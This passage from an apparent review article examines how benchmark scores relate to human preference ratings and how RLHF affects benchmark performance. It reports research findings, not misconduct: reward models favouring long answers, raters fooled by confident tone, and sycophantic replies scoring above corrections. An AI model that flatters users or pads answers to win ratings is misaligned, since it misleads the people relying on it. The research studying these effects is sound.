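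The −0.19 correlation deserves some caution. Benchmark progress changed by a median of only 2 points, which leaves little to correlate, and each change in rating combines the sampling error of two rounds of votes. The agents also got extra time and computing with the votes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. But a developer who had relied on the 0.73 correlation would have learned almost nothing about which chatbots people would like more after further training.

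### Newer estimates

Results from other studies vary widely with the tests and models used. For 13 models that also appear on Arena, Maimon and colleagues found that a simple average of task scores correlated at about 0.86 with Arena's ranking. One task, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, reached 0.97, but it was the best of 44 and they could identify it only after seeing the results. Scores for numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated weakly with the ranking. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to voters rewarding fluency and apparent confidence over qualities that take careful checking. Another possible reason is that few voters ask for graduate-level reasoning.

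In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on school exams had a correlation of 0.86 with people's choices between answers to 47 questions. *Copilot Arena* (2025), however, ranks models by which code suggestions programmers prefer, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most coding benchmarks and 0.62 with Arena's ranking for code. The comparison covers ten models at most, and programmers may prefer suggestions that don't help them finish their work sooner.

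Some benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead of an answer key. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared such rankings with Arena's and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.48, which means the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. *RSI Arena* found that WildBench, a model-judged test of chat answers, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings in the first round. The two mathematics competitions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30.

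Gan and colleagues' audio study measured whether people got things done as well as how satisfied they were. Each of 776 participants held a ten-minute spoken conversation with one of seven models and then rated it. The models' full benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with average satisfaction. Many complaints concerned things the tests barely cover. Among comments expressing dissatisfaction, 43% mentioned robotic speech and 17% mentioned long-winded answers.

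To predict satisfaction better, Gan and colleagues trained a formula that gives some test examples more weight than others, and they report a correlation of 0.98. That figure is inflated because six of the seven models in each calculation were also used to train the formula. In a fairer test, they trained it on five models and used it to rank the other two, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. With 100 well-chosen examples, it ranked 88% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for the same examples without the weights, a gain of about one pair in 21.

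In 40% of the conversations, the participant had a task, such as booking a flight, and the researchers recorded how many of the steps the assistant completed. Across the seven models, satisfaction in these conversations correlated at 0.87 with the share of steps completed. For benchmark scores, the correlation calculated from the study's published figures is only about 0.50. Ratings had an advantage because participants rated the same conversations in which the researchers counted the steps, and could see their progress. Seven models is also a small sample. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that ratings add little. However, participants were slightly more satisfied with Qwen3-Omni, which completed 37% of steps, than with a small GPT-4o audio model that completed 56%.

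Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried reweighting on a much larger scale in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, with more than 4,000 models and about 21,000 test questions. Their method, BenchAlign, gives each question a weight and scores a model by the weighted sum of its results. BenchAlign learns the weights with the same loss used to train reward models, but it compares whole models instead of single answers. Training adds weight to questions that the preferred models tend to get right and the others get wrong.

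This study simulated preferences with reward models instead of collecting human votes. The reward models scored each model's answers to a separate set of 541 prompts. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. Unweighted scores correlated only weakly with the simulated preferences, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.37, while weighted scores reached 0.33 to 0.73. The unweighted correlations may be low partly because each test group contained only models above a certain size, which removes much of the variation that helped in the Llama study.

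The answers to test questions contain more information about preferences than a plain average shows. Extracting it took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 well-chosen models could have been enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found no way to pick them in advance. Reweighting a benchmark this way also removes its independence from preference ratings, which made benchmarks attractive. If the raters or reward models used to set the weights rate confident wrong answers more highly, models that give such answers will get higher scores.

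### Leaked, saturated and narrow tests

A test loses its value if models have seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets a share p of the rest right. Its score is

c + (1 − c)p

A model that would score 60% on a test with no leaked questions scores 64% if a tenth of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly, which could put it ahead of a better model.

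Test questions can leak into training data without anyone intending to cheat. In *RSI Arena*, the agent GPT-6 Astra found MMLU-Pro questions in its training data on the first day and questions from two more tests on the second, and started again from the untuned model both times. Another agent removed more than 200,000 rows of data after similar checks. The usual remedy is to write new questions. AIME 2026 is too recent to appear in most older training data, but Huang and colleagues found that one of its problems had been public before the exam.

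Tests also become worse at distinguishing models as the models improve, which researchers call saturation. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes telling a journalist that MMLU was buggy, leaked and too easy, and that MMLU-Pro was better. If two models score 95% and 97% on a test of 198 questions, the length of the science test GPQA Diamond, the gap is four questions. Chance or a few mistakes in the answer key could account for that. Harder questions make the differences between models visible again. Votes also distinguish models poorly when the requests are easy.

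Harder tests, however, tend to be further from what people ask for. Reiter objects that very few people use language models for the mathematics and complex science that standard tests cover, and that much of what they do want is open-ended, as the usage data suggest. He works on AI for patients and has repeatedly seen models write things that upset them. The journalist had suggested that an ability standard benchmarks can't assess, such as GPT-4.5's greater emotional sensitivity, seems less important. Reiter calls this circular, because people regard an ability as unimportant when they have little interest in testing it, and then have even less reason to build a test. He makes a partial exception for software, where tests are closer to real work. But he adds that researchers often choose the simpler HumanEval over the more realistic SWE-bench, which is complex and expensive to run.

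Supporters can reply that a narrow test may still predict broader quality. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, was among the best predictors of preferences in the Llama study, even though users don't ask chatbots to do this. Maimon and colleagues' eight factors also suggest that many tests depend on the same few skills. But a narrow test predicts broader quality only while training improves those skills together. In *RSI Arena*, the agent Muse Spark 1.3 trained a chatbot on long reasoning traces, and the chatbot scored 67% on AIME 2026, the highest of the ten. In 8.6% of its responses to the public, the reasoning used up the length limit before an answer appeared, and people ranked it eighth.

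## Whether a lower benchmark score means a lost ability

A lower benchmark score after preference tuning matters to users only if the model has become worse at something they need. The model may have lost the ability to do a task. But it may also do the task as well as before and word its answer in a way that the scoring program marks as wrong, or it may need a clearer prompt than it used to. The break-even calculation for InstructGPT may overstate the harm from tuning, because it counts every lost point as something customers would notice.

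### What InstructGPT lost and gained

The table gives OpenAI's zero-shot scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for its largest models (175 billion parameters) after each kind of training. The supervised model learned only from contractors' written answers, while the RLHF model also had preference tuning. The last column shows InstructGPT, the version that contractors preferred to GPT-3. For this model, OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into RLHF to limit the losses.

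| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SST (sentiment) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

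Plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's score by about a third on SQuADv2, half on DROP and nearly 40% on translation. The loss on HellaSwag was much smaller.

The gains are just as uneven. RLHF raised the score by 14 points on RTE, where the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. That is too much to be chance, even with only 277 questions. On SST, where the model judges whether a snippet of text is positive or negative, the score rose 2 points on 872 snippets, which could easily be chance. The TruthfulQA score, the share of answers that are both true and informative, tripled.

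The TruthfulQA result depends heavily on the prompt. The score in the table comes from a prompt with six sample questions and answers. Ouyang and colleagues also tried instructing the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The RLHF model's answers were then true 88% of the time, but both true and informative only 38% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-3. A model can score well on truth alone by declining to answer, which doesn't help the person asking.

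A developer could therefore report a large tax or a large bonus from the same training by choosing different benchmarks.

### Separating forgetting from format and prompts

Most of the DROP loss came before any training on preference ratings. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8, which is 11.7 of the 14.4 points that separate GPT-3 from the RLHF model. The contractors' answers were replies to customers' requests, so a model that imitates them may well write a sentence where the answer key has three words, and F1 penalises the extra words. OpenAI also cut off every answer at the first line break, so a model that opened with an introductory line would have lost everything after it.

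If a loss disappears when OpenAI adds worked examples to the prompt, the model probably still had the ability.

| Benchmark, with worked examples | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On DROP, the supervised model does as well as GPT-3 once it has examples. It could evidently still read the passages and work out the answers, so its low zero-shot score came from the form of its answers or from not recognising the task.

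The RLHF model recovers less. Its deficit on DROP nearly halves, from 14.4 points to 7.5, but on SQuADv2 it shrinks only from 20.6 to 17.8, and in translation from 14.8 to 13.4. Either plain RLHF damaged the abilities themselves, or it made the model worse at copying a format from examples. The scores don't show which, although the second would also be a loss to anyone who relies on examples to steer a model. The scoring of SQuADv2 could account for part of the deficit there. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct reply is "Not in background", and a polite sentence with the same meaning earns little credit. BLEU, the translation score, similarly marks down a free but accurate translation.

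The difference between the supervised and RLHF columns doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because OpenAI didn't start RLHF from the supervised model in the tables. It trained that model on 16 passes through the contractors' answers. It trained the starting model for RLHF on only two passes, with 10% of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, and didn't list that model's scores separately.

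The version of InstructGPT that contractors preferred had lost very little reading ability. With examples in the prompt, it matches GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and trails it by 2 points on DROP and 3 points in translation. Without examples, it trails by 12 points on DROP, and most people don't put worked examples in their prompts. Most people also don't need a three-word answer, but a company whose software reads the answers does, and a change of format can harm that company as much as a lost ability would.

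### When the reward favours long answers

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of answer style more directly. They replaced the reward model with simple formulas, so they knew exactly what the training rewarded. They trained a supervised fine-tuned model separately on each reward and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 judging the answers, and the score on SuperNI, a collection of standard language tasks.

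| Reward | Win rate | SuperNI score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Large reward model (StarlingRM-34B) | 44.0% | 17.3 |
| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length without repetition, and relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| The same, with a separate reward for closed questions | 37.2% | 34.9 |

The length reward is the number of words divided by 100. The repetition penalty multiplies this reward by the share of three-word sequences that are unique, and the relevance term multiplies it by a text-matching model's score for how closely the answer matches the prompt.

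The reward model nearly doubled the win rate but halved the SuperNI score. That drop may overstate the alignment tax, because SuperNI uses ROUGE-L, which penalises extra words much as F1 does. A model that has learned to write at length will score badly whether or not it knows the answers. Rewarding length alone lowered the score to 7.4. Only 64.5% of that model's sentences on AlpacaEval were relevant to the prompt, down from 88.2%, so some of the drop was real deterioration.

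For the last row, Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to sort the training prompts into open ones ("How can I make a good first impression?") and closed ones, such as how many films a series has. They kept the reward for length and relevance on open prompts, but rewarded similarity to a reference answer on closed ones. The SuperNI score stayed at its starting value of 34.9, and the win rate still rose by 14 points. When they assigned the prompt types at random, the score fell to 28.4, so it had held steady because the reward matched the type of prompt.

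This is good evidence that a large part of the tax can come from rewarding one style of answer everywhere. It doesn't prove that the other models had kept all their knowledge, because the reward for closed questions also trained the model on reference answers, which is close to training for the test. But the win rate was about 7 points lower than with the large reward model. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour long answers, so human readers might not have noticed the difference.

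Newer models can still lose points through format alone, as one of the chatbots in *RSI Arena* mostly did.

### Mixing in the original training text

A network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training that changes them to produce answers raters like can also affect translation or reading, and the basic RLHF objective doesn't reward the model for staying good at those. Researchers call any resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

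OpenAI's remedy was to add a term to the objective:

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(z)]

The first part is the reward and the divergence penalty, as before. In the second, z is a passage from the text on which OpenAI first trained GPT-3, and log π(z) is higher when the model predicts that passage well. The coefficient γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, controls the weight of the second part. At each step the algorithm computes one adjustment that would raise the reward and another that would improve prediction of the original text, then applies their sum. The second adjustment partly counteracts changes that please raters but make the model worse at predicting, for example, French web pages.

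In the zero-shot results, the added term recovered 78% of the SQuADv2 loss, 69% of the translation loss and more than all of the HellaSwag loss. It recovered only 15% of the DROP loss, but 74% when the prompt contained examples, which again suggests a format problem. The contractors' ratings hardly changed. The method doubled the training time, because OpenAI used eight passages of old text for every answer the model wrote, and it lost some of the gains on TruthfulQA and RTE.

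OpenAI also tried raising β, the coefficient of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual value did not restore the reading scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the original pretraining text is essential for restoring the scores.

This is probably because the divergence penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. If few of those prompts ask for translation from French, the model can drift far on translation with almost no penalty. A coefficient high enough to prevent that drift would also block the changes that raters want. The model had also had some supervised training before the penalty began, so staying close to that starting point may not restore what it had already lost. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead gave similar results, however,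 so the earlier training can't be the whole explanation.

### Averaging the weights

Most developers who start from someone else's model don't have its original training text. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies that don't need it. They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They applied supervised fine-tuning, then a simple kind of preference tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one that a reward model scored highest.

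As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later. Stopping early therefore reduces the drop in scores but also yields a lower reward. The same was true of the other standard remedies, including penalties on changes to the weights and methods that adjust only a small number of added parameters.

The best compromise came from averaging two sets of weights. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before RLHF and θ for all the weights after it, the new model has the weights

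(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

If α is 0.5, a weight of 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 afterward becomes 0.50 in the averaged model. Averaging takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of α with little compute. For a given reward, averaging kept benchmark scores higher than almost any other method did. It also did better than divergence penalties of three different strengths.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with OpenAI's approach of mixing in old training text, which they could do because OpenLLaMA's training text is public. Mixing in up to four times as much old text as tuning data beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that even this much text is a tiny sample of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so some abilities barely appear in it.

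It's surprising that averaging works at all, because there's no obvious reason why a point halfway between two networks should be a good network. Lin and colleagues offer a simplified account. Suppose each network relies on n features of the text, and each feature misleads it with probability p. The accuracy of one network then rises with

(1 − p)√n

If two networks do similar tasks and share m of their features, the accuracy of their average rises with

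(1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + m)

When the networks share no features, this figure is about 41% larger than for one network, because independent features are unlikely to fail together. There is no gain when the networks share all their features (m = n) or when the tasks have nothing in common. The early layers of a network handle things like word meanings, which matter for both pleasing raters and translating French, so averaging should help most there. In the experiment, averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores.

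The researchers then let α vary across parts of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public chatbot tuned with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These improvements are small, and no people rated the answers, but the results show that some of the published model's drop in scores was avoidable. Lin and colleagues say they have not eliminated the drop.

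Averaging the weights can't show whether a model forgot a skill or lost a habit of giving short answers, because moving the weights part of the way back would restore either one.

### Models that lost nothing

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, used RLHF to tune models of several sizes without any of these remedies, then averaged each model's accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. Only the small models showed an alignment tax, with a lower average after RLHF. For models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the zero-shot average and left the average with worked examples about the same. They called this an "alignment bonus".

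Their explanation is partly size, since other research had found that larger networks forget less when they learn something new. But in OpenAI's results, the larger models lost more. Plain RLHF lowered SQuADv2 scores by 6.6 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11.2 for the 6-billion model and 20.6 for the 175-billion model. The losses on DROP also grew with size. A large model starts with a higher score and so has more to lose. Size alone can't explain why the two companies' findings differ.

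The choice of benchmarks explains more of the disagreement. Anthropic's set had no translation tests and no reading tests scored by word overlap. Much of it was multiple choice, where a wordy style doesn't lower the score. The larger models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. Across these studies, the biggest losses are on SQuADv2, DROP, translation and SuperNI, which all compare a written answer with a short reference. This pattern is what we would expect if format causes much of the drop in scores. But writing a translation is also harder than choosing an option, so real forgetting would show up there sooner too.

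Both studies used HellaSwag, and scores fell at OpenAI under plain RLHF but rose in Anthropic's larger models. OpenAI compared the probabilities of the four continuations, whereas Anthropic listed the options in the prompt for its multiple-choice questions. Bai and colleagues say that listing the options helps large models and hurts small ones, so the prompt format may explain part of the effect of size that they found. They also caution that the training data suited large models better, because the answers that the raters compared came from the 52-billion-parameter models.

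The bonus may not be a new ability either. It disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, so tuning seems to have done roughly what the examples do, which is to make clear what the question calls for. Programming is a cleaner case, because the wording of an answer doesn't affect whether it passes unit tests. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations with almost no code in them. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved slightly more of the HumanEval problems, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. But the model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

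This distinction may not matter much to users. Someone who types a plain request gets more from a model that responds well to it, even if an expert could have prompted the untuned version to give the same answer.

### Exam scores and confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after preference tuning. The average was 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after it, so by the usual measure tuning did not reduce the model's ability.

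Tuning damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its chosen answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. On part of MMLU, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. Accuracy can stay the same while calibration worsens, because the model's probabilities can change without much effect on how often it ranks the right option first.

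RLHF could cause this because the reward depends on which answer the model gives and not on how sure it is. Training therefore pushes probability towards answers that score well, whether or not the evidence for them is strong. Bai and colleagues observed a similar narrowing and warn that such shifts make tests based on probabilities unreliable. After tuning, their models were less than a tenth as likely to complete a phrase like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

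Someone chatting with GPT-4 never sees these probabilities, but a company's software might use them. For example, a company that sorts insurance claims with a model might send every claim below 90% confidence to a member of staff. If the model were overconfident, more of its wrong decisions would skip that check. Neither exam scores nor preference ratings would reveal that the model had lost the ability to judge how likely it is to be right.

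### Turning the tuning up and down

A 2025 experiment measured how the tax changes with the strength of tuning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, added one extra layer at the bottom of a model and trained only that layer, leaving the original ones unchanged. When the model answers, it runs both with and without the new layer and blends the two sets of scores for the next token:

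λ · (scores with the new layer) + (1 − λ) · (scores without it)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original supervised model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. Values above 1 exaggerate the changes from tuning. The researchers trained the layer with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences from an AI judge, not people. Another model also judged the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems.

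| Strength (λ) | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: win rate | Llama 3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1-8B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 8.3% | 57.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.5% | 60.1 | 14.0% |
| 1 | 72.7 | 45.1% | 60.7 | 24.4% |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 50.8% | 57.9 | 29.8% |
| 2 | 65.5 | 50.3% | 54.7 | 34.3% |

Qwen's mathematics score falls at every step, by almost 17 points in total. Llama's rises a little and then falls to just below where it began. The same data and method therefore had very different effects on two models of similar size. Qwen's score may have fallen further because it started 25 points higher.

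The largest drops occur at settings stronger than the training itself produced. At λ = 1, Qwen is down 9.5 points and Llama is up 3.6. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2 lowers Qwen's mathematics score by another 3.5 points without improving its win rate.

Knowledge was much more stable. On MMLU, Qwen fell from 71.4 at the weakest setting to 69.3 at the strongest, and Llama stayed at about 60. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, by 4.7 points for Qwen and 6.8 for Llama. As in the earlier studies, tuning seems to do less harm to choosing an option than to working through a problem. Format may again explain part of Qwen's fall on GSM8K, because a program has to find the answer in the model's text.

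The experiment's design preserves the original model, so setting λ back to 0 restores Qwen's score of 82.2. In that sense, the tuning destroyed no ability. But a person using Qwen with the tuning at full strength gets the lower-scoring model, and usefulness depends on what the model does in use.

A conversation from the same study shows how a prompt can bring back an ability that seems lost. The model read a puzzle about five coloured cars in a car park and correctly identified the secretary. When it was next asked to list the car colours from last to first, it gave a list of popular car colours, beginning with black. When the researchers added "According to the above passage", it put the five cars in the right order. Zhu and colleagues attribute such lapses to tuning on UltraFeedback, which contains only single exchanges and so taught the model to treat each request on its own. Qwen's score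 for second replies fell from 7.0 out of 10 without tuning to 5.6 at λ = 2. After an extra round of supervised training on longer conversations, the score at that setting was 7.1.

People who chat with a model would quickly notice this fault and have to repeat themselves to get around it, but a rater who compares single answers would never see it.

### Training on checkable answers

The newer training stage that rewards checkable answers can raise mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues compare a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with DeepScaleR, a version that other researchers trained further by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and from 30.0% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME competition. The answers also became about a third shorter. The AIME gain could be luck because the test is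 so short, but accuracy also rose on a third test.

Here the training signal and the benchmark measure nearly the same thing, so a gain is expected. But such gains affect how to read the scores of current models. If one stage of training lowers a model's mathematics score by 5 points and another raises it by 10, the published score shows a gain of 5 and hides the earlier loss. Identifying the effect of preference tuning requires scores taken after each stage.

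Rewarding correct answers can also go too far. Zhu and colleagues retrained the DeepSeek model to copy exaggerated versions of DeepScaleR's behaviour. Moderate exaggeration preserved accuracy and shortened the answers further. After repeated rounds, AIME accuracy fell to 14.6%, half the starting model's, as the reasoning became too brief for hard problems.

Response length matters for reasoning models in a way it didn't for GPT-3, because they work out the answer in the text they write. Zhu and colleagues trained an extra layer to make a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer without its long working. On AIME 2024, the average response shrank from 10,576 tokens to 619 and accuracy fell from 51.7% to 11.3%, though the original layers were unchanged. At a halfway setting, the model used 38% fewer tokens on the easier MATH-500 problems and its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points,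 which someone waiting for an answer might gladly accept. On AIME, the same setting lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

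## What human raters reward and what they miss

Preference tuning makes a model more useful only if the people whose ratings guide it can tell which answers will help them. Researchers have tested this by looking for features that raise ratings without improving the answer, such as extra length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Some of the best-known findings date from 2023 and 2024, and later work has weakened two of them.

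### Length

Raters often prefer the longer of two answers, which may contain more information or only look more thorough. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and artificial preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

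They sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of the tuned and untuned models within each band. If tuning made answers clearer or more accurate, the reward should rise even between answers of equal length. They also trained models on a reward that depends only on the number of tokens:

1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer matches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows win rates against the supervised model.

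| Preferences | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and only about 2% came from other changes. The 2% is a rough figure because tuned answers were so much longer that few length bands contained both tuned and untuned answers. Even with a more restrained version of the training, the share from other changes was only 15%.

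The judges in these contests were language models imitating human annotators, and they may themselves favor longer answers. But length can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of the WebGPT contests, even though these answers were longer than those from the model trained on the length reward.

Much of the bias towards length came from the reward models. Raters favoured longer answers only slightly in all three sets of preferences, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. After the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because the model had relied mostly on length.

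Kim and Seo found that length helps only up to a point. When they trained on a reward based only on length, scores from a strong separate reward model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Singhal and colleagues had stopped training at 400 steps or fewer. The complaints about long-winded answers in the audio study suggest that people tire of length.

### How Arena adjusts for style

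Arena has tried to measure the effect of length and formatting on real votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γz)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The new term z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's in that contest, and γ measures how much voters reward extra length. A computer fits γ and all the strengths together. The full version has four such terms, for length, headers, bold text and lists.

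Each difference is relative, calculated as (A − B) / (A + B) and then normalised. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival's would win 56% of contests against an equally strong model. That advantage equals about 43 Elo points, compared with about 5 for lists.

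The adjustment moved some models a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th in the overall ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

The method estimates γ by comparing contests in which the length gap differs. If a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the formula attributes the extra wins to length. But the longer answer may have won because it included a warning that the shorter one left out. The adjustment would then penalise the model for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. In its results, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when the formula left out length, which shows that the coefficient for one feature can include the effect of another.

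The adjustment also can't correct for anything it doesn't count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Even with these additions, the adjustment doesn't correct for a false claim made in a neutral tone.

Some people object that clear formatting is useful, so a ranking that adjusts for it is less accurate. For example, someone installing software probably makes fewer mistakes with numbered steps than with a paragraph. This objection seems right for people who read the answers themselves, but it doesn't hold for a company whose software passes the text to another program, where headers and bold type may only get in the way. The adjusted ranking estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and layout, while the unadjusted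 one reflects which answers people preferred as written. Neither measures how much the formatting actually helps people. To measure that, researchers would have to give people the same content in two layouts and compare how well they used it.

### A confident tone

People may also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked which errors affect an answer's overall rating. One group of crowd workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors did.

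The crowd workers also had trouble judging each type of error separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch didn't affect whether the statements were true. Their poor overall impression of an answer apparently influenced how they judged its accuracy.

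In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

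This is fairly direct evidence that tone affects judgements of fact, though the researchers did the careful check themselves and had a hypothesis to confirm. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2 Chat sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality, but it is only one model, and it differed from the others in more than its training on preferences. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more confident.

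Surface features can sometimes help raters judge accuracy. In this sample, the careful check found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, while crowd workers saw about as many in both. A rater would have been right to trust technical language a little more.

Arena found a weak correlation between factual accuracy and votes, which fits the main result. But Arena didn't measure tone, so a confident tone is only one possible reason for the weak correlation.

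### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a formula to predict the raters' choices from those labels. The formula was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

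Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped, but when a user is wrong, an answer can't both be truthful and match the user's beliefs.

To test that case, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, wrote a user message that states it and asks for a comment. They used a reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, so the replies were about as persuasive as the researchers could make them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still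 scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so they had no pride at stake. The experiment therefore shows how well outsiders can tell a good argument from a bad one, but it is weak evidence of how people react to being corrected.

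Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), which points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to judge how valid users' claims were and how much each answer agreed with the user. The comparisons came from Anthropic's data, Arena votes and Community Alignment, a dataset built by annotators in five countries. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

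| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
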